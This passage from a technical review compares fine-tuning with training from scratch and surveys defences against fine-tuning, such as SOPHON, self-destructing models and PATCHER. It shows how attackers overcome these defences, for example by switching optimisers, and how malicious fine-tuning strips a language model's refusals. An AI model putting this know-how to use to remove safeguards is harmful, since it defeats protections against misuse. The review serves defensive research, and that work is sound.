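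Several recent experiments trained the same architecture both from scratch and from pre-trained weights. Shahriar (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Lightweight CNNs for Resource-Constrained Devices*, trained EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, for 20 epochs each way. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) compares 200 epochs of training from scratch with 50 epochs of fine-tuning for a larger EfficientNet on images of single cells. *IViT* (2026) reports on a vision transformer that classifies skin lesions, using 19,000 images and 100 epochs.

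Two more papers use optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compares nine pre-trained models with four trained from scratch. *OCT Data is All You Need* (2025) trains one vision transformer both from pre-trained weights and from scratch, on a set of over 2,000 scans and on one of about 400.

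| Task | Fine-tuned (%) | From scratch (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.35 | 96.93 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.13 | 80.70 | 5.43 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 78.08 | 66.18 | 11.90 |
| Single cells | 91.35 | 87.99 | 3.36 |
| Skin lesions | about 94 | about 66 | about 28 |
| OCT, averages over different models | 96.94 | 91.76 | 5.18 |
| OCT, one transformer, over 2,000 scans | 90.1 to 90.9 | 90.9 to 91.0 | 0 to −0.9 |
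| OCT, one transformer, about 400 scans | 57.36 | 60.35 | −2.99 |

The gaps range from 28 points to slightly below zero, and some depend more on how the from-scratch model was trained than on the backbone. Shahriar used the same training recipe for pre-trained and random weights, and warns that the experiment doesn't show the best that random weights can achieve. Shahriar's largest gap, on Tiny ImageNet, has another likely cause. The dataset consists of shrunken ImageNet pictures, so the pre-trained network had probably already been trained on many of them, with their labels.

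On skin lesions, the pre-trained transformer reached 84 per cent after five training steps, while the one trained from scratch was at 57 per cent and later levelled off at 66. Someone without a pre-trained backbone wouldn't have to use a transformer, though, and a convolutional network might well do better on 19,000 images. The first OCT comparison has a similar weakness. Its best from-scratch model reached 95.57 per cent, which is just below the worst pre-trained model's 95.65 and only 2.4 points below the best. In the other OCT experiment, the pre-trained transformer learned faster at first but ended level or slightly behind, even with 400 scans.

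The single-cell result is stronger evidence for a real gap in accuracy. The model trained from random weights had four times as many epochs as the fine-tuned model and still scored 3.4 points lower, so it would need more than four times as many epochs to match the fine-tuned accuracy and may never match it.

Fontaneli and Comin (2026), in *Evaluating SAM-based and Convolutional Architectures in Thin Retinal Vessel Segmentation*, tuned their models more thoroughly than most. They compared pre-trained and randomly initialised versions of MedSAM on marking the blood vessels in an image, running 100 trials for each version on each of four datasets. MedSAM is a vision transformer with 94 million weights that its developers had trained on over a million medical images. The random version took more epochs to approach its best score on every dataset. Its deficit in the final score was smallest on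 the dataset with the most training images. Across all their models, a search took 58 GPU-hours on average, which gives an idea of how much compute an adapter needs to find good settings.

Yet the backbone brought little advantage over the best alternative on the smallest dataset, which had 16 training images. Fine-tuned MedSAM scored 81.3, where 100 means perfect overlap with the true vessels, and a convolutional network with about 70,000 weights, trained from scratch, scored 81.1. Each image contains many labelled pixels, so a small network can learn a lot from 16 images. On the largest dataset, with 600 images, MedSAM scored 92.2 and the best convolutional network trained from scratch scored 90.2.

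Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, measured compute directly. They took two backbones pre-trained on prostate scans and adapted each to five tasks, such as finding lesions and sharpening images. Training from scratch took between 1.4 and 3.2 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning. They kept all or most of each backbone frozen during fine-tuning, which reduces the compute needed for each step, so part of this modest saving doesn't come from faster learning. They also didn't measure how long each method took to reach the same accuracy.

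None of these experiments repeats the 2018 measurement on a current backbone with separate tuning and many training lengths. Fine-tuning still learns faster than training from scratch in nearly all of them, so that part of the result has held up. But an owner can't assume that the number 17 applies to a new model. It is a reasonable first guess for an ImageNet backbone and several thousand target images. For a backbone like DINOv3, it may be far too low on some tasks, because no practical amount of training from scratch reaches the same accuracy.

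### The cost of adapting an image generator

Training a generator from scratch takes much more compute than training a classifier. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, an openly available text-to-image model, on ten ImageNet classes at 256 × 256 pixels. This took 15,000 steps and one GPU-hour on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. They also trained a generator of the same general type from scratch on 200 ImageNet classes, which took 200,000 steps and 393 GPU-hours on four H100s, a much faster data-centre processor. Fine-tuning therefore took 0.1 GPU-hours per class, about a twentieth of the almost 2 GPU-hours per class needed to train from scratch.

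This estimate is rough and probably low. The ratio would be larger on equal hardware. Dividing by the number of classes also assumes that a ten-class generator needs a twentieth as much training as a 200-class one. The reduction may be much smaller, because a generator has to learn to produce plausible pictures of anything before it can produce a good golf ball. If ten classes needed as much training as 200, the ratio would be 393.

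The two generators were about equally useful as sources of extra training data for a classifier. Lu and colleagues' ten-class classifier reached 86.5 per cent accuracy when they added pictures from the fine-tuned model and 86.2 per cent when they added pictures from the other generator.

### Similarity between the tasks

Kornblith's team found that the benefit of pre-training fades as the new labels move away from ImageNet's. Huang and colleagues tried to measure task similarity by how much a backbone's features changed during fine-tuning. For one backbone, pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of scans, the closest task was correcting distorted images, where training from scratch took 3.2 times the resources of fine-tuning. The most distant task was grading the suspicion of cancer, where training from scratch took 1.4 times the resources and fine-tuning was hardly more accurate. With only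 five tasks per backbone, this is suggestive at best. Huang and colleagues also write that they froze this backbone, so it is unclear how its features could have changed.

Visual similarity between the pre-training and target images is, on its own, a poor predictor of the head start. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) compares backbones for recognising animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Pre-training on ImageNet gave higher accuracy than pre-training on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of similar pictures. Pre-training on both did not improve accuracy further but reduced the number of epochs needed. ImageNet's greater variety may have mattered more than Snapshot Serengeti's closer match to the target images.

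The evidence is mixed for satellite images. *CGEarthEye* (2025), which presents a backbone for such images, attributes weak transfer from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, to the difference between satellite and ordinary images. But Siméoni and colleagues found that the version of DINOv3 trained on web images slightly outperformed the satellite version in classification.

A pre-trained backbone can speed up training even on pictures in which nothing is recognisable. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned an ImageNet backbone on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. The gain in accuracy was largest on photographs, but the backbone sped up training on all four. They then cut the pictures into smaller and smaller blocks and shuffled them, until only scattered pixels remained. The backbone still sped up training,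 although shuffling had destroyed the shapes and textures that its features should depend on.

On photographs and clip art, the backbone's relative advantage in accuracy did shrink as the blocks got smaller, but fine-tuned models kept learning about as fast as before, while training from scratch slowed drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that pre-trained weights also carry low-level statistics, such as the range of pixel values to expect. They measured speed by accuracy on the training pictures, so it partly reflects memorising. Still, an owner can't assume that a restricted task is safe because it looks nothing like the pre-training data.

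### Amount of data and size of model

The clearest formula for how data and model size affect the head start comes from language models. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pre-trained networks on English text and fine-tuned them to predict Python code. They also trained networks of the same sizes on Python alone. They expressed the head start as an amount of data:

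D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of weights, excluding those that only encode words and positions. D_T, the effective data transferred, is the number of extra characters of Python that a from-scratch model of the same size would need to match the fine-tuned one. The exponent α describes how D_T grows with D_F, and β describes how it grows with N. The constant k sets the overall scale. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

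For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, so pre-training is equivalent to about 470 times the adapter's own data. Hernandez and colleagues put the multiple at about 1,000 in the closest measured example, so the formula is accurate to within a factor of about two. With ten times as much Python, D_T grows only by half and the multiple falls to about 70. Making the model ten times as large raises D_T by a factor of 2.4.

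The formula also reflects how similar the pre-training data is to the fine-tuning data. When half of the pre-training data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. With these values, D_T in the same example would be about 550 million characters.

The formula applies only when data is scarce, meaning at most a tenth of what a model needs to get within 1 per cent of its best possible performance. With plentiful data, pre-training could hurt performance. Models with a million weights did better when trained from scratch than after pre-training once they had over 100 million characters of Python. Some small pre-trained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data they should have needed. Pre-training seems to leave the weights in a state that a small network has trouble getting out of, which Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. They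 didn't test whether better settings would prevent this, and larger models may behave differently.

The study used text and code, so its numbers don't apply to images. Even within text they vary a great deal. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) finds large benefits from pre-training for mathematical papers and no clear benefit for the genome of a house cat. But Kornblith's team also saw, on images, that a backbone matters less as the adapter's data grows. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports the same pattern for a small model trained on images and text together. Pre-training helped with every amount of fine-tuning data, and helped most when there was little.

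Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted a formula for images, using vision transformers with 2.5 to 38 million weights:

E = E_∞ + D_p^(−a)/λ_p + M^(−b)/λ_m + D_f^(−c)/λ_f

E is the error rate after fine-tuning, and E_∞ is the part that no amount of data or model size removes. D_p is the amount of pre-training data, M the model size and D_f the amount of fine-tuning data. The exponents and the λ constants come from the fit. In the experiments, pre-training data had the largest effect on the error and fine-tuning data the smallest.

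This formula can help to compare two backbones, but it can't measure a head start. Its terms are added together, so doubling the pre-training data lowers the predicted error by the same amount whether the adapter has a thousand images or a million. That doesn't fit the FGVC Aircraft result, where the benefit vanished as images were added. And for a model without pre-training, D_p is zero and the predicted error is infinite.

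Larger image models seem to gain more from extra pre-training data. When Sun and colleagues switched from ImageNet to JFT-300M for pre-training, object detection on COCO improved by about 1.9 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. An owner who measures the head start on a small model in a family may therefore underestimate it for the largest.

### Which layers the adapter trains

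The same backbone can look harmless or very helpful depending on how much of it the adapter updates. Khazem (2026), in *AdapterTune*, compared training only the head, training all weights, and training small added modules called adapters while the backbone stays frozen. The adapters have about 1 per cent as many weights as the full network. These are the accuracies for a vision transformer with 22 million weights:

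| Task | Head only (%) | Adapters (%) | All weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0 | 84.9 | 79.6 |
| House-number digits (SVHN) | 54.5 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 90.5 | 93.5 | 89.5 |
| Dishes | 68.8 | 85.0 | 86.5 |

For pets (cats and dogs), which ImageNet covers well, training only the head is nearly enough. For house numbers, training only the head fails, but the other two methods score above 96 per cent with the same backbone. The low scores for full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and pets should be read with some caution, because Khazem used one learning rate for all three methods and it was probably too high for full fine-tuning.

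Freezing the backbone can also hide differences between two backbones. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compares DINOv3 weights with ordinary ImageNet weights for finding defects on steel. The two scored almost the same with the backbone frozen (62.4 and 62.0), but when all layers were trained, the DINOv3 model learned faster and reached a higher final score.

Freezing the backbone is a sensible choice for someone adapting a model with very little data. Kornblith and colleagues found that a linear classifier on frozen features did as well as fine-tuning or better with 47 to 800 images in total. An assessor modelling someone who has a few dozen images should include this low-compute option.

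### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Fine-tuned networks tend to end up near the weights they started from. Neyshabur and colleagues measured this using the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two sets of weights. After fine-tuning on photographs, a network lay 165 units from the pre-trained weights, and two separately fine-tuned networks lay 193 apart. Two networks trained from random weights on the same task lay 815 apart. The figures for clip art and sketches were similar. For chest X-rays the contrast was much weaker, with 200 units between fine-tuned networks and 255 between networks trained from random weights.

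The fine-tuned networks also shared their features and made similar mistakes. To see whether they had found the same solution, Neyshabur and colleagues mixed the weights of two trained networks, θ₁ and θ₂, in varying proportions:

θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ between 0 and 1

Performance stayed good all the way along the line between the weights of two fine-tuned networks, so both networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss. Performance collapsed partway along the line between two networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights.

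A simple picture of the head start is that pre-training brings the weights into a region that already contains good solutions for many tasks, so fine-tuning has to move them only a short distance. Earlier checkpoints from the same pre-training run gave equally good fine-tuned models, as long as training had already entered the loss basin where it finished. Owners should therefore guard these checkpoints as carefully as the final weights.

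The picture also suggests defending a model by changing the region around the released weights so that it no longer contains good solutions for the restricted task. How well this could work may depend on the backbone. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that when vision transformers had been pre-trained for longer, small disturbances during fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 more easily led to separate solutions with a barrier between them. The single basin that Neyshabur's team found with a 50-layer convolutional network may therefore not be typical of heavily pre-trained transformers.

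## Training a backbone to resist a restricted task

Before releasing a backbone, an owner can try to move its weights away from good solutions to a restricted task. Most methods train the backbone further on examples of that task, using a loss that rewards failure. Early methods only made the model perform badly on the task before fine-tuning. Later ones simulate fine-tuning during training so that the model also performs badly afterward.

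### Non-transferable learning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, trained image classifiers to do well on the owner's own domain and badly on another. Hong and colleagues write the basic loss of such methods as

L = L_source − λ · L_restricted

L_source is the model's loss on the owner's domain, L_restricted is its loss on the restricted domain, and λ is the weight given to L_restricted. Training minimises L, which reduces errors on the owner's images and increases them on the restricted ones.

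The restricted loss can grow without limit and swamp the rest. Wang and colleagues therefore cap it:

L = L_source − min(β, α · L_restricted), with α = 0.1 and β = 1

Once the restricted loss reaches 10, making the answers even worse gains nothing, and training concentrates on the owner's domain.

They also noticed that training might lower this loss by changing only the classifier on top and leaving the backbone almost as it was. A few labelled images would then be enough to train a good new classifier. So they multiplied the restricted loss by a measure of how differently the backbone represents the two domains:

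L = L_source − min(β, α · L_restricted · L_distance)

L_distance is a capped and scaled version of the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the features of the two domains have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become less similar.

Even this doesn't guarantee much protection against fine-tuning, because a backbone could give all CIFAR-10 pictures very different features from the owner's pictures and still keep frogs apart from trucks. Ding, Su and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-transferable Pruning* that a high loss on the restricted domain can come from features that don't separate the classes, or merely from a wrong assignment of features to classes. A classifier that labels every frog as a truck and every truck as a frog gets all of them wrong, but swapping two outputs would correct it.

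Accuracy before fine-tuning can't distinguish a defended model from an ordinary one. Deng and colleagues trained a non-transferable version of their ImageNette classifier, with CIFAR-10 as the restricted domain. It started at 10.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The undefended classifier started at 9.3 per cent because its outputs stood for ImageNette classes. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning all layers, the non-transferable model reached 84.4 per cent with its original last layer and 86.7 per cent with a re-initialised one, about the same as the undefended model.

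The defence slowed the start of one of these runs. With the old last layer, accuracy was only 11.7 per cent after one epoch but 72.5 per cent after five. When the adapter trained only a new last layer, the non-transferable model reached 56.2 per cent, against 44.5 for the undefended one. Perhaps the extra training on CIFAR-10 pictures had made the backbone better at processing them. That training had also lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6 to 90.2 per cent.

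The method can still be useful for what Wang and colleagues designed it to do, which was to prove who owns a model and to stop people from running it on unauthorised data. Poor accuracy in the released model is enough to stop someone who runs it without retraining.

### Simulating an adapter

To make a model resist fine-tuning, its owner has to include fine-tuning in the loss. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed doing this with meta-learning, which trains a model according to how well it learns afterwards. Researchers normally use meta-learning to produce models that pick up new tasks quickly. Henderson's team reversed this goal for a harmful task, aiming to increase the compute, data and skill needed to adapt the model until an adversary would rather start from scratch.

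The measure of success is the gap in performance on the restricted task between training from the released weights and training from random ones, when the adversary has a fixed number of examples. Each starting point gets the same search for a good training procedure, and the defence succeeds if the released weights do no better than the random ones. A second measure covers compute, but the experiments tested only the one for data.

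The algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring, has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a simulated adapter takes the current model, attaches a head for the harmful task and fine-tunes for K steps. The outer loop then checks the harmful loss after each of those steps and updates the released weights:

θ ← θ − η∇(ℓ_desired − (1/K) · Σ ℓ_harmful,k)

Each update lowers the loss on the task the owner wants to keep and raises the simulated adapter's final loss on the restricted task. The algorithm also trains the adapter's head and learning rate to lower that final loss, so the model trains against an increasingly capable adapter. If the restricted task has only two possible answers, the model might just learn to swap them, so the algorithm applies the best linear correction to the adapter's outputs before computing the harmful loss.

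Henderson and colleagues tested this on short professional biographies using BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The model had to keep its ability to identify a person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. With ordinary biographies, even a randomly initialised model learned to identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples, so pre-training gave almost no advantage for the defence to remove. They therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". They ran the defence for 50,000 outer steps.

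The adversary could then make 50 attempts with different learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and frozen layers. Henderson's team let this adversary choose settings using the whole evaluation set, which a real adversary with few examples could not do. They repeated the search six times. For every number of examples they tried, fine-tuning the defended model worked about as well on the gender task as training a randomly initialised model.

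Simulated fine-tuning was essential to this result. An older method, adversarial censoring, is also designed to remove information about the harmful task from the features, but it does not simulate fine-tuning. It had no visible effect on what the adversary could learn. With 16 simulated steps, the adversary's performance fell almost to the level of a random start, even though the adversary could fine-tune for up to 1,000 steps.

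This is good evidence that the idea can work, but only on a small scale. The experiment used one pair of tasks and one tiny model, and the adversary did not try methods such as adding adapter modules. The defended model learned professions from few examples better than BERT-tiny did, but it had already trained on professions during the defence. Henderson's team did not test whether people could still fine-tune it for other permitted tasks, which is the main use of a backbone.

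### SOPHON's two loops

SOPHON applies a similar idea to image models. Deng and colleagues choose the released weights θ to minimise

−E[L(φ(f_θ(x)))] + μ · E[L(f_θ(x))]

The first average is over restricted images, and φ stands for fine-tuning with a randomly chosen method. The second average is over images from the original task, and μ sets how much that task counts. No formula gives the outcome of fine-tuning, so SOPHON estimates it by running short simulations. Each round has four steps:

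1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on restricted images for 50 steps, updating all layers with the Adam optimiser. The copy may keep its last layer or get a new one, and the learning rate and batch size vary at random.
2. After each of the 50 steps, measure how well the copy does on other restricted images, and add up the results.
3. Use this total to change the released weights so that the same kind of fine-tuning would work less well.
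4. Take an ordinary training step on the original task.

The first three steps form the fine-tuning suppression loop, and the last is the normal training reinforcement loop. In the experiments, the two loops alternated for 800 rounds. Three GPUs each simulated one adapter per round, for a total of about 120,000 simulated fine-tuning steps. The main test attack lasted 5,000 steps.

An exact calculation in step 3 would trace how a small change to the released weights affects each copy through all 50 updates. That requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. SOPHON avoids this by computing the gradient at the fine-tuned copies and applying it directly to the released weights. Deng's team acknowledge that this approximation may make the defence less accurate.

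### Why maximising cross-entropy is unstable

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, so maximising it looks like the obvious way to make one fail. Let z_i be the network's score for class i, ŷ_i the probability it derives from the scores, and c the correct class. For one image, cross-entropy is −log ŷ_c. Its gradient with respect to each score is

∂L/∂z_i = ŷ_i − y_i

where y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In ordinary training this gradient shrinks as the network improves, so the updates settle down. When training maximises the loss, the gradient grows as the network gets worse, and the loss itself has no upper limit. Deng and colleagues show five runs in which the loss jumped, diverged or stopped being a valid number.

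They replaced cross-entropy with losses that training can minimise. Inverse cross-entropy is

L = −log(1 − ŷ_c)

and falls as the network gives the correct class less probability. Its gradient is ŷ_c for the correct class and −ŷ_i · ŷ_c/(1 − ŷ_c) for every other class i, so all of it vanishes as ŷ_c approaches zero.

Their other loss pushes the network towards giving all C classes the same probability:

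L = −(1/C) · Σ log(C · ŷ_j), with gradient ŷ_i − 1/C

This is lowest, and the gradient is zero, when every class has probability 1/C. The table gives the gradient on the correct class's score for a task with ten classes.

| Loss | Correct class at 90% | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (maximised) | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| Inverse cross-entropy (minimised) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
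| Equal probabilities (minimised) | 0.80 | 0 | −0.09 |

Deng's team used the two replacements more than 200 times without any instability. The choice between them also affects what the defence blocks. Inverse cross-entropy needs labels, so an owner could in principle use it to block the classification of faces by race without affecting other uses of face pictures. The equal-probability loss needs only the pictures and suppresses every kind of classification on them.

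### What SOPHON takes from the adapter

The defended CAFormer kept 96.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNette. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it reached 15.2 per cent when fine-tuning kept the original last layer and updated all the weights, and 13.3 per cent with a new last layer. When only the new last layer was trainable, it reached 10.4 per cent, close to random guessing.

The defended model reached 15.2 per cent, 69.6 points below the undefended model's 84.8 per cent. But an attacker could instead train from scratch and reach 62.7 per cent in the same number of steps, so the defence lowers what an attacker can achieve by at most 22.1 points.

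Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other restricted tasks and networks. CINIC-10 extends CIFAR-10 with downsized ImageNet images, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The last column shows how much accuracy an adapter loses if they can train the same network from scratch.

| Restricted task and network | Defended model after 20 epochs (%) | Apparent loss (points) | Loss with training from scratch (points) |
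|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CAFormer | 15.2 | 69.6 | 22.1 |
| CINIC-10, CAFormer | 8.8 | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| STL-10, CAFormer | 11.0 | 60.7 | 25.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN), CAFormer | 19.6 | 73.6 | 8.4 |
| MNIST, CAFormer | 11.8 | 87.2 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 16.7 | 54.2 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 18.0 | 66.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 11.9 | 61.5 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 12.0 | 59.5 | 0 |

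The apparent loss is largest on MNIST, but the defence achieves almost nothing there. Anyone can train a good digit classifier from random weights, so pre-training gave ResNet-18 no advantage for the defence to remove.

These results also depend on the optimiser. The main test used Momentum, which barely raised the defended model's accuracy. With Adam, accuracy stayed at about 10 per cent for ten epochs, then rose to 23.2 per cent at epoch 15 and 50.2 per cent at epoch 20. It was still rising, so Deng's team trained for another 30 epochs and reached 75.6 per cent. Adadelta, which also adjusts its own step sizes, reached 78.8 per cent. They report that these results were 10.1 to 13.4 points better than training CAFormer from scratch, but took about ten times the effort. By their definition, this is a partial success for the adversary.

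SOPHON seems to delay adaptation more than prevent it. Simulating 50 steps of fine-tuning produced a model that resisted fine-tuning with Adam for about 2,500 steps, but someone adapting the model could keep training past that point.

It is less clear whether the adapter would want to use the defended backbone, since VGG trained from scratch reaches the same 78.8 per cent in only 20 epochs. Both options leave the adapter roughly 11 points below the undefended CAFormer fine-tuned with Adam. With the full training set and Jordan's recipe, the adapter would lose nothing by starting from random weights.

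Some other runs suggest that the defended model still contained useful information about CIFAR-10. At the two lowest learning rates, its accuracy was about 1 per cent after 20 epochs, far below random guessing. A network can be wrong that consistently only if its outputs still depend on the correct class. At the highest learning rate, accuracy averaged 39.2 per cent over five runs with a standard deviation of 34.8 points, so some runs must have recovered much more than others. The undefended model's accuracy varied just as much at that rate. An average over runs is a poor guide to what someone adapting the model can achieve, because they can keep the best run.

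The defence also makes the model less accurate for legitimate users. ImageNette accuracy fell from 99.6 to 96.2 per cent, so the model made more than nine times as many mistakes. VGG, the smallest network tested, fell from 95.4 to 91.2 per cent. An owner also can't judge from accuracy on the original task whether customers can still fine-tune the backbone for permitted tasks. If the owner restricts CIFAR-10, for instance, the defence might also make the backbone less useful for other small pictures of animals and vehicles.

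Deng's team tested SOPHON with many learning rates and batch sizes, but ran only preliminary experiments with LoRA, in which the defence still worked. Hong and colleagues independently retested SOPHON with a different network and found much weaker protection.

### A defended diffusion model

Deng and colleagues also defended a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. During training, the network predicts the random noise ε added to a picture. The usual loss is the mean squared error between the prediction ε̂ and the true noise. Maximising this loss causes the same problem as maximising cross-entropy, because the gradient, 2(ε̂ − ε), grows with the error.

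SOPHON's replacement loss is the mean squared size of the predicted noise, ε̂. Minimising it on restricted pictures teaches the network to predict no noise, and the gradient, 2ε̂, shrinks to zero as the network learns to do so. The model then leaves noisy restricted pictures as they are.

The generator was pre-trained on CIFAR-100, with CelebA faces as the restricted domain. Before fine-tuning, the defended model's loss on faces was 0.990, compared with 0.477 for the undefended model. Twenty epochs of fine-tuning reduced the defended model's loss only to 0.705, and it could hardly remove noise from faces. Training from scratch reached a loss of 0.479 in the same time and produced fairly good faces.

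Accounting for the option of training from scratch shrinks this result even more than the one for classification. After 15 epochs on faces, the undefended generator had a loss of 0.445 and the defended one 0.750, a difference of 0.305. But an adapter could train from scratch instead and reach 0.483, so the defence could raise their loss by only 0.038, about an eighth of that difference. The defence also raised the loss on the original CIFAR-100 task from 0.478 to 0.500. That increase of 0.022 is noticeable beside 0.038, although losses on different datasets aren't strictly comparable.

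Training from scratch would be a much worse fallback for someone trying to adapt a modern text-to-image model, so a defence could achieve more, but it would also have to work on a far more complicated system. *Patronus* (2025), which presents a defence for text-to-image models, argues that existing non-fine-tunable methods don't carry over easily because these models have several components and much more extensive pre-training.

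### Removing weights as well as changing them

Ding and colleagues tried to make adaptation harder by pruning, which sets many of a network's weights to zero. Their loss combines the owner's task and a capped penalty for doing well on the restricted one with a third term:

R = γ · (distance between class averages) / (spread within classes)

Here γ sets the weight of the term, and both distances are computed from the features of restricted images. Reducing R pulls the classes together and spreads out the images within each class until the classes overlap. This addresses the weakness of non-transferable learning, which could leave the classes separate. The method alternates between adjusting the model's weights and removing unneeded ones, and may remove up to 99 per cent of them.

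The measure of success compares fine-tuning with training from scratch on different numbers of images. The score is the area between the two curves of accuracy against the logarithm of the number of images. It is positive if the backbone still helps and negative if it does harm. Pruning scored −0.54 on average. For a VGG network and 20 pairs of digit datasets, ordinary non-transferable learning scored from 0.16 to 1.64.

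Since the adapter can train from scratch, a score of −1.56 is no better for the owner than −0.07, and the positive scores matter more. Pruning left four of the 20 pairs above zero, and the highest scores, 0.50 and 0.51, were for moving between photographed house numbers and synthetic digits. These datasets look alike, so a model probably can't keep reading one while losing everything useful for the other.

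With larger images, the method reduced accuracy on the original task more. Ding's team pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds from ImageNet, to restrict its use on ImageNette. The pruned model's accuracy on ImageNette was 68.7 per cent, compared with 83.3 per cent for a model trained on ImageNette itself, but its accuracy on ImageWoof fell from 64.8 to 58.6 per cent. The team also reports that the method is sensitive to its settings, including how many weights it removes.

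### Longer simulated attacks

If SOPHON stops resisting after a few thousand fine-tuning steps because it simulates only 50, longer simulations might help. The best evidence comes from language models. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a method for preserving a model's refusals of harmful requests when an attacker fine-tunes it.

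Running hundreds of simulated steps before every update would be too expensive, so PATCHER reuses each simulated attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 updates, it then trains the model to refuse harmful requests both with and without that change:

L(θ) = α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ), with α = 0.5

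The main experiments used 15 simulated attacks of 300 steps each for 15,000 updates. This required 4,500 simulated steps, compared with about 120,000 for SOPHON's 800 rounds. Training in the main experiments took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when attack and defence ran in parallel on separate GPUs.

PATCHER gave little protection against a 2,000-step attack when it simulated 50 steps of fine-tuning. Protection improved quickly as the simulation grew to 300 steps, but further increases helped less and less. This is probably because the attacker fine-tunes on different examples from the defender, which moves the weights in a different direction however long the simulation runs.

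Other results support that explanation. After an attack, a model with 1.5 billion weights and ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 56.0 per cent of one set of test requests. PATCHER reduced this to 18.2 per cent when the attacker's harmful examples came from the same collection as the defender's. When they came from a quite different collection, PATCHER reduced the rate only from 76.1 to 71.4 per cent. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

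These numbers don't apply directly to image backbones, because PATCHER protects behaviour the model already has, while SOPHON tries to stop a model from learning a new task. Still, an image defence may also not keep improving with longer simulations.

### Defending without examples of the restricted task

All of these defences need examples of what the owner wants to prevent. Collecting examples of some harmful tasks is itself risky, and Henderson and colleagues warn that it can also affect the well-being of the people who label the examples. An owner who worries about unlicensed commercial use may not know which tasks to include.

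Wang and colleagues proposed a version of non-transferable learning that uses only the owner's data. A generator alters the owner's images, and the classifier learns to fail on the altered versions, in the hope that it will then fail on all data outside the owner's domain. This might suit a finished product such as a parking camera, but it makes little sense for a backbone whose owner wants customers to adapt it to new domains.

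Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, criticise SOPHON and similar defences for needing data or goals from the restricted task. They propose an alternative for language models. Early in pre-training, they choose 70 per cent of the weights and update only those from then on. They release all the weights but keep the selection secret. Anyone who fine-tunes the model without knowing the selection will also change the weights they froze, which they argue destabilises fine-tuning.

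After full fine-tuning without the secret, a defended model with 1.1 billion weights scored 2 to 16 points lower on nine language tests than an ordinary fine-tuned model. It still learned a good deal: its score for judging whether film reviews are positive, for example, rose from 51 to 76 per cent, compared with 83 for the ordinary model. The method doesn't target any particular task, so it also hinders customers with harmless projects, and giving them the secret only partly restores their results.

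## Slowing down fine-tuning of released weights

An owner can also leave a backbone's features unchanged but make training on them slow. Someone adapting the model could in principle still reach the same accuracy, but would need more computing resources. Most of these defences change the curvature of the loss, which limits how far gradient descent can move the weights at each step. Another changes the network's architecture so that each step takes more memory and time.

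### Why curvature sets the speed of training

The Hessian, H = ∇²L, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it shows how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Its singular values measure the curvature along its principal directions, from σ_max for the most curved to σ_min for the least. Their ratio is the condition number:

cond(H) = σ_max / σ_min

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is ½(σ_max·a² + σ_min·b²), where σ_max is much larger than σ_min. This loss is a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. One gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − ησ_max and b by 1 − ησ_min. If η is above 2/σ_max, a overshoots by more each time and training diverges. If η is 1/σ_max, a reaches its best value in one step, but b covers only a fraction σ_min/σ_max of its remaining distance each step. So the steepest direction limits the learning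 rate, and the flattest direction determines how long training takes.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, start from a standard bound for bowl-shaped losses:

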